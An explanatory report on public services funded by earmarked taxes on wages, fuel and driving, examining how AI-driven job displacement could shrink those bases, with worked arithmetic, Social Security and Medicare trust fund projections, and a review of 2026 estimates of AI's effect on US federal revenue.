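# Public services funded by taxes on work and driving that AI may replace

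## How public services come to depend on taxes on human activity

Governments pay for public services from general tax revenue, which they may spend on anything, and from earmarked taxes, whose proceeds the law reserves for a single purpose, such as pensions or roads. Many earmarked taxes fall on things people do for other reasons, such as earning wages, buying fuel, parking a car or holding a professional licence. The revenue depends on enough people continuing to do these things. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work or the driving, this revenue can dwindle while the need for the service stays much the same.

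A tax base is what a government taxes. Wages are the base of a payroll tax, which employers, workers or both may pay. Litres of fuel are the base of a fuel tax, and a levy on telephone companies may be based on their revenue. *Could Earmarking Taxes Help Reduce the Federal Deficit?*, by Stewart, Berlin and Gale, gives the main American examples. Payroll taxes feed the trust funds of Social Security (the federal pension and disability scheme) and Medicare (federal health insurance, mostly for people over 65), unemployment insurance taxes support unemployment benefits, and fuel taxes support transport projects. In this American sense, a trust fund is a government account that receives an earmarked tax and can spend only what it holds.

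Many governments earmark revenue for particular services, but the share varies widely. Resolve to Save Lives, in *Should health tax revenue be earmarked?* (2026), counts at least 80 countries that earmark some revenue for health. Among US states in 2005, Alabama earmarked 84 percent of its revenue and Rhode Island 4 percent, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Americans also use "earmark" for money that a member of Congress directs to a favoured project at home. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy distinguishes this practice from dedicating taxes, and only dedicated taxes raise the problem of a shrinking tax base.

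People often call all these services public goods, meaning services the public pays for collectively, and that loose sense suits this subject best. Economists define the term more narrowly. *The Earmarking of Government Revenue* (McCleary, 1991) summarises Paul Samuelson's model from the 1950s, in which every taxpayer by definition consumes the same quantity of a public good. National defence comes close to this. The narrow definition excludes pensions, because a cheque that goes to one retiree cannot also go to another, although pensions are among the largest things that taxes on wages pay for.

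### Why governments tie a service to something else

Wages are easy to tax because employers report them to the tax authority, so workers have little chance of hiding them. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, finds that taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of their income where employers or other third parties report most of it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Where third parties report little or nothing, as with plumbers and other sole traders, taxpayers misreport about 55 percent. The higher figure is probably imprecise, because the IRS adjusts its findings upwards for evasion that its auditors miss, but the gap is far too wide for that adjustment to explain.

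Fuel taxes are even easier to collect. The federal government collects nearly all of its fuel tax from roughly 850 registered firms when the fuel leaves the refinery or tank farm. The Congressional Research Service, in *Mileage-Based Road User Charges*, puts administrative costs at less than one cent per dollar raised. Drivers pay the tax as part of the pump price and don't have to file anything.

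Neither wages nor fuel use quite causes the costs that taxes on them cover. People grow old whether or not anyone pays wages. Fuel use is more closely tied to road costs, since a car that burns more fuel has usually gone further, but most of the costs that drivers impose on highways depend on the miles they drive, as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) points out in *Alternative Approaches to Funding Highways*. A tax base is incidental when a government chose it because it was easy to collect from and something else causes the cost. This difference can be harmless for decades, but it begins to matter when the tax base and the need no longer rise and fall together.

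Governments usually defend an earmarked tax by saying that the users are paying, rather than that the tax is convenient. This argument rests on what economists call the benefit principle, under which people pay tax according to what they receive, and it fits some charges well. *Earmarking State Tax Revenues* (Michael 2012), a briefing for the Minnesota House of Representatives, gives the examples of park fees that pay for parks and hunting licences that pay for services to hunters. In other cases the connection between taxpayers and the service is weak or absent. McCleary's example is a liquor tax that pays for schools, which moves money from drinkers to pupils and doesn't show how much schooling the public wants.

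Even the fuel tax, the textbook example of a user fee, can partly replace a general tax. Minnesota exempts motor fuel from its general sales tax because the special fuel tax applies to it. Michael reports an official estimate that the exemption cost the state $759 million in fiscal year 2012, a little under 90 percent of what the fuel taxes raised. By that estimate, most of the drivers' "user fee" would otherwise have gone into general revenue.

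In theory, a fair system would charge each citizen according to the benefit they get from each service. But as McCleary notes, people have a motive to understate how much they value a service if an honest answer would raise their taxes. Governments therefore settle for such rough matches, based on things officials can see and count.

The third motive is political, and it may have been the decisive one for Social Security. In the summer of 1941 Luther Gulick, a public administration expert then working at the US Treasury, suggested to President Franklin Roosevelt that the payroll taxes of the 1930s had been a mistake. The Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum*, which contains Gulick's note of the conversation, records that Roosevelt conceded the economic argument but defended the taxes because they gave workers a legal, moral and political right to their pensions. With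 those taxes in place, he said, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." This is one man's record of a private talk, but it is consistent with the argument defenders of earmarking still make, that a programme with its own tax does not have to compete for money every year.

Earmarking also helps governments raise taxes. Voters may reject a tax increase if they don't know where the money will go, or new spending if they don't know who will pay for it. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1963 that tying the tax to the spending can get both approved. In 2008 Minnesotans voted to raise their sales tax to fund clean water, nature and the arts. Michael calls it the state's largest single tax increase of that decade and thinks it may have passed because the causes were popular. Resolve to Save Lives argues that in many countries a firm earmark for a popular service may be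 the only way to get a health tax passed.

Most economists remain doubtful about earmarking. McCleary reviewed the World Bank's experience with road funds, local taxes and the extensive earmarking systems of Turkey and Colombia, and concluded that the practice had generally not worked very well. Governments withheld the money, failed to update tax rates or suspended the arrangement. The objection most relevant to AI is Michael's, that once a service has its own tax, the revenue from that tax may determine the service's funding, regardless of what it needs. Tobacco tax revenue, for example, can fall steadily for years, and the programme that depends on it shrinks too.

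### Rate times base

The arithmetic behind all this is short:

revenue = rate × base

If a service costs a given amount, the rate that exactly pays for it is the break-even rate:

break-even rate = cost ÷ base

Social Security's trustees use the same figure, which they call the cost rate. Based on their *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), it was about 13.7 percent of taxable wages for the retirement fund in 2025, while income was 11.24 percent.

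A hypothetical city pays for its buses with a 5 percent payroll tax. Local wages total 1,000 million a year, so the tax raises 50 million, which is what the buses cost. Employers then hand some of the work to software, total wages fall by a fifth, and the tax raises only 40 million. The city can cut bus service or raise the tax rate.

| | Before | Wages fall, old rate | Wages fall, old service |
|---|---|---|---|
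| Wages (the base) | 1,000 million | 800 million | 800 million |
| Tax rate | 5% | 5% | 6.25% |
| Revenue | 50 million | 40 million | 50 million |
| Result | Budget balances | Spending falls by 20% | Rate rises by 25% |

The tax rate has to rise by a larger percentage than the base fell because a smaller base must fund the same spending. If the base falls by a share *d*, spending at the old rate also falls by *d*, but the rate must rise by *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) to keep spending level. The rate doubles if the base halves and rises to ten times its old level if the base shrinks by nine tenths, at which point the tax is no longer workable in practice.

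Both outcomes in the table are somewhat optimistic. A higher payroll tax makes human workers more expensive relative to software, so it may push employers to automate further. If wages in the example fell by another 2 percent, the break-even rate would be about 6.4 percent. Costs can also rise. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect payroll tax revenue to fall as a share of the economy just as the need for retraining and other support grows. If the invented city also used its payroll tax to help the people who lost their jobs, and its costs rose to 60 million, it would need a rate of 7.5 percent, one and a half times the original rate.

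Savings can delay the choice but not remove it. A pay-as-you-go system uses today's contributions to pay today's benefits, so it has little saved and a fall in the tax base affects it almost at once. Some trust funds, including Social Security's, still hold reserves from better years. Once Social Security's reserves run out, the programme could pay out only what it receives, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Social Security*.

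### How AI can shrink a base

AI can cause what economists call displacement, the loss of paid human work because a machine does the task. Faivre and Cen (2026) observe in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that payroll taxes apply only to human labour, so a firm that automates a job may no longer owe the tax on it. Revenue from licence fees that each human practitioner pays could fall in the same way. Korinek and Lockwood trace about three quarters of US federal tax revenue to labour.

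Job losses in one office do not shrink the payroll tax base if the workers find other jobs at the same pay. The base also depends on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. This share has declined in recent decades, and many economists expect AI to lower it further. Total wages equal the labour share times national income, so fast growth can make up for a falling share. If the share dropped from 60 to 50 percent while national income grew by a fifth, total wages would not change. The risk to payroll tax revenue therefore depends largely on whether national income grows fast enough to offset any fall in the labour share.

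AI can also reduce revenue from charges on human error by preventing the error. A traffic fine is, in effect, a tax on bad driving. If software keeps a car to the speed limit and stops it at every red light, the city collects no fines from it for speeding or running red lights. Unlike a loss of wages, a drop in violations is the official purpose of the fines. The lost revenue becomes a problem where a court or town is used to spending it on something else.

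The new machine may instead run on a different input. Robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver, are often electric. *Electric Vehicle Taxes and the Federal Highway Trust Fund* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records the argument that electric cars use federally funded roads but incur no federal fuel tax. AI is only an indirect cause here, because an electric car with a human driver incurs no fuel tax either, and a petrol robotaxi is taxed at the same rate per litre as any other petrol car. But AI can speed the change if driverless electric fleets take trips that people would otherwise have made in petrol cars, and those trips still wear out the roads.

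### Four questions to ask of each tax

Streams of money that look alike can be in quite different trouble. Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. How directly does AI touch the base? A payroll tax loses money as soon as software takes a paid job and the worker finds nothing comparable. A fuel tax loses money only if the software also happens to drive a car that burns less fuel.

2. How large is the stream? Payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of federal tax revenue, by Korinek and Lockwood's count, so even a small percentage loss is a national problem. Parking charges are trivial on that scale and may still matter a great deal to one city's budget.

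3. What does the law do when the stream falls short? A trust fund with no reserves has to pay less or wait for new legislation. Elsewhere a legislature may be free to top up the earmarked money from general revenue. Freedom on paper can mislead, however: Minnesota's legislature may supplement every one of its earmarks, and Michael finds that in practice it sometimes treats the earmarked sum as all the programme will get.

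4. How easily can another base take over? For roads the usual candidate is a road usage charge, a fee per mile or kilometre driven, whatever powers the vehicle. For lost wage taxes, Korinek and Lockwood favour a consumption tax, which is a tax on what households spend, such as a sales tax or value added tax. There are also proposals for a token tax, a tax on the units of text or data that an AI model processes, or on the sale of them. Each would have to be reasonably cheap to collect, and here the old bases set a high standard. The Congressional Research Service reckoned in 2016 that a mileage charge on every private vehicle could mean as many as 256 million points of collection, in place of 850.

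## Payroll taxes for pensions and hospital care in the United States

Most federal payroll tax revenue goes to Social Security and to the part of Medicare that pays for hospital care. Both programmes face a shortfall within seven years, mainly because the population is ageing. AI could make that shortfall larger or smaller.

### How the money comes in

Social Security taxes wages at 12.4 percent. The worker and the employer each pay 6.2 percent, and self-employed people pay both halves. The tax applies only up to an annual cap, $184,500 per worker in 2026. Of the 12.4 percentage points, 10.6 go to a fund for pensions and survivors' benefits (Old-Age and Survivors Insurance), and 1.8 go to a separate fund for disabled workers.

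Medicare's hospital tax is 2.9 percent of earnings, split equally between workers and employers, with no cap on taxable earnings. Workers also pay an extra 0.9 percent on earnings above $200,000, or above $250,000 for a married couple filing together, and employers don't match it. Congress did not link those thresholds to inflation, so more people cross them every year. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees, who oversee the funds, project in their yearly summary, *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), that about 80 percent of workers would pay the extra tax by 2100. The figures in this table are also theirs.

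| | Retirement fund | Disability fund | Hospital fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate, worker plus employer | 10.6% | 1.8% | 2.9%, plus 0.9% on high earnings |
| Taxable earnings in 2026 | Up to $184,500 | Up to $184,500 | All |
| Income in 2025 | $1,249 billion | $201 billion | $462 billion |
| Payroll tax as a share of income | 91% | 96% | 87% |
| Cost in 2025 | $1,449 billion | $161 billion | $444 billion |
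| Reserves at the end of 2025 | $2,338 billion | $223 billion | $256 billion |

The rest of the income is mostly interest on the reserves and income tax that better-off pensioners pay on their benefits.

General revenue pays about three quarters of the cost of Medicare's cover for doctors and prescription drugs, and patients' premiums pay most of the rest. Officials reset both amounts every year to match the expected cost, so this fund cannot run out of money in the way the pension and hospital funds can. If AI reduced taxable wages, the loss would affect this cover only through the general budget, where Congress can replace one tax with another without changing the programme.

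### When a fund runs out

Each fund keeps its savings in special Treasury bonds. Since 2021, the retirement fund has spent more than it has taken in, and it cashes in bonds to cover the difference, which was $200 billion in 2025. Once the bonds are gone, the law does not allow the fund to borrow to keep paying full benefits. The statute does not set the size of the resulting cut, which equals the gap between the benefits people are due and the money coming in.

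| Fund | Reserves last until | Benefits payable then | Benefits payable in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | Late 2032 | 78% | 62% |
| Retirement and disability, if combined | Third quarter of 2034 | 83% | 65% |
| Hospital | Second quarter of 2033 | 89% | 93% |

The disability fund does not run out at any point before 2100 in the Trustees' projections.

Munnell (2026) stresses in *Social Security's Financial Outlook* that payroll tax would keep coming in if the fund ran out, so the program would not be bankrupt. But she calculates that the pension of a typical worker who retires at 65 would drop at once from about 36 percent of earlier earnings to about 29 percent.

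Some news reports say pensions would be cut by 17 percent in 2034, and others say by 22 percent in 2032. The 2034 date treats the retirement and disability funds as one. The disability fund took in about $40 billion more than it spent in 2025 and has reserves, so pooling the two would keep full pensions going for nearly two more years and make the eventual cut smaller. But the funds are legally separate, and the disability fund's surplus cannot pay pensions unless Congress changes the law. *1983 v. 2032* (Edwards 2026), a Roosevelt Institute history of the last big reform, recounts that Congress once let the retirement fund borrow from the disability fund, in the early 1980s, after the retirement fund's reserves had run out. Munnell treats 2032 as the date that will force Congress to act, because that date holds under current law.

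Other forecasters' pension projections are close to the Trustees'. *Social Security Outlook, June 2026* (Shin, 2026), a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, shows the retirement fund running out in February 2033 and the combined funds in February 2035. The CBO also expects the retirement fund to run out in 2032, but it projects a deeper cut in benefits, averaging 28 percent in the following years, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026). Forecasters disagree more about the hospital fund. The CBO expects it to remain solvent through 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, at least three years longer than the Trustees expect.

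None of these dates depends on AI taking jobs. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) reports that there are about 2.6 workers for each Social Security beneficiary and projects that the ratio will fall to 2.3 by 2034, when most baby boomers will have retired. In its view, only Congress can materially change the date.

### What the wage cap does

A worker earning $60,000 and their employer together pay $7,440 a year in Social Security tax. On a $400,000 salary they pay $22,878, because the tax is capped at $11,439 each for 2026, according to The Tax Adviser's *Social Security wage base and COLA announced for 2026*. The higher salary is nearly seven times larger but brings in only about three times as much tax.

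If competition from AI cuts a lawyer's pay from $400,000 to $184,500, the Social Security funds lose nothing. If the lawyer loses the job altogether, the funds lose $22,878 a year. The hospital tax applies to all pay, so the hospital fund would lose about $8,050 a year from the pay cut alone if the lawyer is single.

Social Security doesn't tax wages above the cap, so its revenue also depends a good deal on which jobs AI replaces. Twenty jobs at $60,000 and three jobs at $400,000 both add up to $1.2 million in wages, but Social Security collects $148,800 from the twenty jobs and $68,634 from the three. The occupations that Penn Wharton lists as most exposed to AI include office administration, sales, management and law, which together employ many people on each side of the cap.

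Social Security also loses revenue when pay moves from below the cap to above it. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk earning $60,000 with software and gives the $60,000 to a manager who already earns $400,000. Total wages stay the same, but Social Security loses $7,440. The hospital fund gains $540, because the clerk's pay was taxed at 2.9 percent and the manager's raise is taxed at 3.8 percent. If the firm keeps the $60,000 as profit instead, both programmes lose all the payroll tax on it.

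The share of wages subject to Social Security tax has already fallen without AI. Edwards notes that 90 percent of all wages were taxable under the cap in 1983. The reformers of that year intended to keep the share there, and expected that raising the cap automatically with the average wage would be enough. But between 1983 and 2000 the real earnings of the top 6 percent of workers grew by 62 percent, while everyone else's grew by 17 percent. Much of the growth was therefore above the cap, and the taxable share is now about 82.5 percent. Edwards estimates the loss at roughly $112 billion a year, or 9 percent of Social Security's payroll tax revenue.

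### What workers get back

Lower total wages also lead, eventually, to smaller pensions. Social Security bases a pension on a worker's average earnings over their best 35 years. If someone earning $60,000 a year in today's wages loses their job after 25 years and never works again, the average includes ten years of zeros and comes to about $42,900 instead of $60,000. The pension falls by a smaller proportion because the formula replaces a larger share of low earnings than of high ones. Smaller pensions offset some of the lost tax, but the tax stops immediately, while the savings may take decades to arrive.

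Some displaced workers draw money from the fund sooner. Edwards writes that during the recession of 2007 to 2009, many older people who couldn't find work claimed a reduced pension at 62 or applied for disability benefits. The share of people who lost their jobs and found new work within six months had fallen from about 75 percent in ordinary times to 61 percent.

The law ties the formula for new pensions to the national average wage, with a two-year lag. The 2026 amounts are based on the 2024 average of $69,846.57, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Social Security Changes for 2026*. Once someone starts receiving a pension, it rises with consumer prices, whatever happens to wages. The increase for 2027 will be 3.6 percent, according to Kiplinger's *2027 Social Security COLA is 3.6%*.

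New pensions are linked to the average wage, so they could rise if AI removes mainly lower-paid jobs. If nine workers earn $60,000 and one earns $400,000, their average wage is $94,000. If three of the $60,000 jobs disappear, the average rises to about $108,600, although no one has had a raise. New pensions would go up by about 15 percent while taxable wages fell by a quarter. A real labour market would never shift this far, but even a small shift would raise new pensions as the tax base shrank.

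### Why raises help the fund and job losses hurt it

Tax revenue rises as soon as wages do, but most pension spending does not, because benefits for people who have already retired rise only with prices. The table shows the effect with taxable wages set at 100. The Trustees project that Social Security's 2026 income, excluding interest, will be 12.9 percent of taxable wages and its costs 15.4 percent. The table's two lower rows are illustrations that assume income changes in proportion to taxable wages.

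| | Taxable wages | Income | Cost | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 projection | 100 | 12.9 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Everyone's taxable pay rises 10% after inflation | 110 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| One job in ten disappears | 90 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 3.8 |

A 10 percent rise in total taxable pay halves the shortfall, while a 10 percent fall increases it by half. The gain from higher pay fades as better-paid workers retire on larger pensions. The loss from missing jobs also fades as displaced workers retire on smaller pensions, but more slowly if they are young when they lose their jobs.

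Faster wage growth therefore helps less over the long run than the table suggests. In 2026 the Trustees raised their forecast of real wage growth through 2035 from 1.44 to 1.72 percent a year. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget reports that stronger growth in productivity and earnings improved the 75-year balance by 0.10 percent of taxable wages. The total 75-year shortfall is 4.42 percent of taxable wages.

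### What the Trustees assume about AI

An agency spokesperson told Barron's that the Trustees make no explicit assumptions about AI or any other future technology, but that their productivity figures implicitly reflect assumptions about technology (O'Brien 2025, *How AI Could Cause Social Security to Run Out of Money Sooner*).

The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, but no consensus on how much it will raise productivity or for how long. The agency's actuaries left their assumption for long-run productivity growth at 1.63 percent a year, based on long historical averages. Growth was slower than that between 2007 and 2019, and they reason that any gain from AI would help return it to the rate they already assume, so a moderate gain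 would not require a higher forecast.

Even so, Munnell thinks the Trustees are too optimistic. The Trustees assume that productivity will grow by an average of 1.62 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, while the CBO expects about 1.3 percent over much the same decade. AEI notes that the CBO's lower forecast already includes a 0.1 percentage point boost from AI.

The Social Security Trustees make two other assumptions that matter at least as much. Labour compensation, meaning pay and benefits plus the income of the self-employed, was about 58.0 percent of GDP in 2025, and the Trustees project that it will rise to 61.2 percent by 2035. It rises to 60.5 percent even in their pessimistic scenario, although many economists expect AI to reduce it. If the share stayed at its 2025 level, total labour income in 2035 would be about 5 percent lower than the Trustees project, before any losses to AI. They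 also assume that the taxable share of wages will stay near 82.5 percent, so their main forecast does not allow for another period like the one after 1983, when the highest wages grew faster than the rest.

### Would AI bring depletion forward or delay it?

O'Brien writes that widespread job losses would cut payroll tax revenue and empty the reserves sooner, while higher productivity and wages would make them last longer if the workforce kept growing. Neither effect is likely to change the date they run out by much, because that date is so close.

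Goldman Sachs estimates that 2.5 percent of American jobs are at risk if AI spreads across the economy and cuts employment in proportion to the productivity it adds. If all of those jobs had disappeared at the start of 2026 and had paid average wages, the retirement fund would lose about $28 billion a year at 2025 wage levels, or some $200 billion by the end of 2032. By then the fund will be short by well over $300 billion a year, so the lost revenue would make its reserves run out roughly half a year sooner. Wages 2.5 percent higher than projected would delay that date by about the same amount.

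When the pension fund's reserves run out in 2032, its income is expected to cover 78 percent of benefits. Paying full benefits from then on would require 28 percent more income than the Trustees expect. Nearly all of that income is payroll tax, so taxable wages would have to be almost 30 percent above the forecast, assuming that higher wages did not raise new pensions.

In the best-known estimate of the upside, which O'Brien reports, Penn Wharton found that larger-than-expected wage gains from AI would close only 4 percent of the 75-year gap. In a separate analysis, Penn Wharton researchers estimated that AI would permanently add less than 0.04 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Even if growth were much faster, it would help Social Security only if it raised wages below the cap, which becomes less likely as AI does more work by itself.

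Writing in August 2026, Edwards finds little evidence that job losses from AI have begun, and thinks it unlikely that any technology could destroy jobs the way a recession does. Her evidence on recessions is more useful than that prediction. After the 2007 downturn, which cost 8.8 million jobs, the fund's projected depletion date moved from 2041 to 2037 in a single year and never moved back. In 2020 some 22 million people lost their jobs in two months, but the long-term outlook hardly changed because most of them were soon back at work. The damage to the fund comes from long spells without wages. Edwards concludes that the outcome depends on how well the government helps people back into work. But jobs came back after both recessions, and people disagree about whether they would come back after automation.

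The risk seems tilted towards earlier depletion. The Trustees' forecast already assumes healthy productivity growth and a recovering labour share, so it counts some of the gains AI might bring, but it includes no losses from automation. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* adds that nobody yet knows whether AI will lengthen or shorten careers. Shorter careers would reduce payroll tax revenue and make it harder for people to offset a 22 percent benefit cut by working longer.

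AI could affect the size of the benefit cut more than its date. While reserves last, lower wages drain them faster but don't reduce benefits, as they would once the reserves run out. If taxable wages in 2032 were 10 percent lower than projected, the retirement fund could pay about 71 percent of benefits instead of 78, and if they were 10 percent higher, it could pay about 85 percent.

The hospital fund is the most sensitive of the three. Its reserves cover only about half a year of spending, but its income and costs are nearly equal, so a small change in wages can move its depletion date by years. It also depends more on high salaries than Social Security does. Widespread pay cuts among lawyers and managers would reduce its income within months, but might not affect the pension funds at all.

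## Estimates of what AI would do to federal revenue

The trust funds depend almost entirely on wages, but the federal government as a whole also taxes profits, dividends and capital gains. If AI moves income from workers to business owners, the Treasury can collect some of the lost tax from the owners. Several teams of economists estimated the overall effect in 2026. The most pessimistic expect a revenue loss on the scale of a recession, and the most optimistic expect the yearly deficit to shrink by as much as $2.2 trillion. The estimates differ mostly because the teams disagree about how much AI will speed up economic growth and who will receive the extra income.

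### How much revenue depends on work

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two estimates of the share of federal revenue that comes from taxes on labour income. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, treat 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 as tax on labour income. Three months later, Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, put the share at about two thirds.

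The 84 percent is all individual income tax plus all payroll tax, but individual income tax also covers dividends, interest, capital gains and the profits of many smaller firms, whose owners report them on their personal returns. Taxes on pay alone come close to Wenger's figure. View from the Peak's *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*, a newsletter article that uses IRS data, gives about $1.95 trillion of income tax withheld at source in fiscal year 2025 and $1.58 trillion of Social Security and Medicare tax. Together they were about 68 percent of that year's federal revenue of roughly $5.2 trillion.

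In their Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood give an estimate in between, of three quarters. Individual income tax brings in about 49 percent of federal revenue and payroll taxes about 36 percent, according to Global Government Forum's *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank*. The estimate of three quarters therefore excludes about a fifth of income tax revenue, and the estimate of two thirds excludes more than a third of it. The lowest estimate is the best guide to what AI puts at risk, because revenue from taxes on dividends and capital gains would probably rise if AI raised profits.

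### Who finds work, and who sets the price

Price and Suresh describe four scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and in how AI companies price their products. A company with no serious rivals could charge nearly as much as the workers used to cost and keep most of it as profit. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it, and customers gain from cheaper goods and services.

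| | Displaced workers find similar jobs | Displaced workers don't find jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **AI sold at a monopoly price** | A revenue shock equivalent to a recession | Most of the lost wages become profit, which the government taxes at about half the rate |
| **AI sold at cost** | A similar shock, with thinner profits to tax | Taxes on wages and on profits both fall |

Revenue would fall even when displaced workers find jobs at similar pay, presumably because people earn little and spend less between jobs. Price and Suresh consider a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce and a hypothetical case in which it replaces all human labour.

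If the workers AI replaces don't find new jobs and AI companies charge monopoly prices, the money that had gone to wages becomes profit, and the Treasury collects less tax on it. Price and Suresh calculate that the government would have to roughly double the corporate tax rate, now 21 percent, to collect as much from the profits as it had from the wages.

Federal revenue is lowest when AI is cheap and the workers it replaces stay unemployed. Firms whose work AI can do for almost nothing lose customers or cut their prices, leaving little profit to tax. If prices fall across the economy, tax receipts can shrink in dollars even though people can buy as much as before. Social Security would be especially exposed, because the law raises benefits when prices rise but does not lower them when prices fall.

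The revenue loss would also depend on which jobs AI replaces. Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of Americans' work hours over the next 15 years, and that highly paid workers such as lawyers, analysts and software developers would be hit hardest. Those workers pay a large share of all income tax. They pay no Social Security tax on wages above the cap, so losing their jobs would hurt general revenue more than the pension funds.

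### Thirty years of faster growth

Price and Suresh focus on lost wages, while Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, start from the extra output. Dynan and colleagues take the CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056, add faster productivity growth, and vary who receives the gains, leaving tax and benefit law unchanged. They don't say how likely each scenario is.

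| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Reduction in debt by 2056, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 39 points |
| 2 | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth, as both pay and capital income | 49 points |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth, as both pay and capital income | 49 points |
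| 4 | 1 point | 6% | The top fifth, as capital income only | 49 points |
| Variant of 4 | 1 point | 6% | The top fifth, as both pay and capital income | 94 points |

In the first scenario, the economy is about 16 percent larger after three decades than it would otherwise be. Revenue grows only slightly faster than the economy, which accounts for just 2 of the 39 points. Federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30. For example, pensions already being paid rise only with prices, and the budgets Congress sets each year fall from 6.1 percent of GDP to 4.5 percent. Dynan and colleagues warn that some of this improvement may be illusory, because Congress has usually kept revenue, and most spending outside the largest benefit programmes, fairly steady relative to GDP.

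Debt falls further in the second scenario because people with high incomes pay higher tax rates. On average, households in the top fifth pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The extra income brings in more income tax but less payroll tax, because more earnings are above Social Security's cap.

The third scenario adds lasting job losses, which leave about 3 million more people out of work at any given time. These losses don't change the debt estimate, because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up the lost output by working longer hours or gaining skills. Without that extra output, GDP would be lower and debt would fall by less.

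The fourth scenario makes a similar assumption, except that machines and software replace the missing workers. GDP is 35 percent higher after three decades even though 6 percent fewer people work. Growth this fast would cut debt by 94 points if highly paid workers shared in the gains, enough to bring it below today's level. But all the extra income goes to owners of capital, and the government taxes capital more lightly. Dynan and colleagues work out the tax rate in four steps:

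1. New investments that earn just enough to cover their funding costs face low taxes. The CBO puts the rate at about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for commercial buildings, and Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent as a rough average.
2. Existing assets and unusually high profits face higher taxes. The corporate tax takes 21 percent. Owners then pay an effective capital gains rate of about 9 percent on the rest, because they can postpone the tax until they sell and their heirs can avoid much of it. The combined rate is 1 − (0.79 × 0.91), or 28 percent.
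3. If half the new capital income is of each type, the average rate is 19 percent.
4. An allowance for tax evasion lowers it to 15 percent.

That rate is 42 percent below the 25.9 percent that the top fifth pays on average. Dynan and colleagues therefore cut the extra tax revenue from growth by 42 percent, which shrinks the debt reduction from 94 points to 49. The 49-point reduction matches the second scenario because twice the growth happens to offset the lower tax rate.

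The evasion allowance is a guess that makes a large difference. Without it, the tax rate would be 19 percent and debt would fall by about 65 points, assuming the reduction changes in proportion to the tax collected. But the capital gains rate could be too high. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, mentions a 2024 IRS study that found an effective rate of about 5 percent.

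The calculation also doesn't account for the fact that some of the wages of people who lose their jobs would become capital income. It applies the lower tax rate only to the extra income from growth. Dynan and colleagues think the effect on revenue might be small, because low-paid workers may face a federal tax rate close to or below the one on capital.

Total federal revenue would probably rise. Labour compensation is about 58 percent of GDP, so if 6 percent of jobs were lost and those jobs had average pay, the lost compensation would be about 3.5 percent of GDP. Taxing that income at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent would reduce revenue by about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, while the extra growth would bring in about 5 percent of GDP a year by the end of the period. But the trust funds would lose all the payroll tax on the lost wages.

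### The next ten years

A study by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre that models tax and spending policy, projects revenue only to 2030. TaxProf Blog summarises it in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. In the study's rapid-growth scenario, federal revenue in 2030 could be up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, above the CBO's forecast. The increase would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of national income.

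The shift towards capital would therefore cost the Treasury roughly $200 billion a year by 2030. The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37 percent, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), while companies pay 21 percent on profits and investors pay at most 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments also hold much capital that the government taxes lightly. Even the full $216 billion is only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the CBO expects in 2030. The slow-growth scenario hardly changes revenue.

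Iselin and Nunn also find that revenue depends on which workers gain. Revenue rises if AI widens the pay gap, because more income is taxed in high brackets, and falls if AI narrows the gap, perhaps by competing with lawyers and analysts.

Economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis are more optimistic about growth. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. Bove reports that this would be worth $2.2 trillion by 2036. But Harris and colleagues identify five side effects that could cancel more than half the gain:

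- Better medicine could help people live longer, adding about 3 million people of retirement age by 2036.
- Income could move from labour to more lightly taxed capital.
- About 6 million fewer people could be working, and more people could need income support.
- Higher interest rates could add about $60 billion to the cost of federal debt.
- Military competition over AI could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

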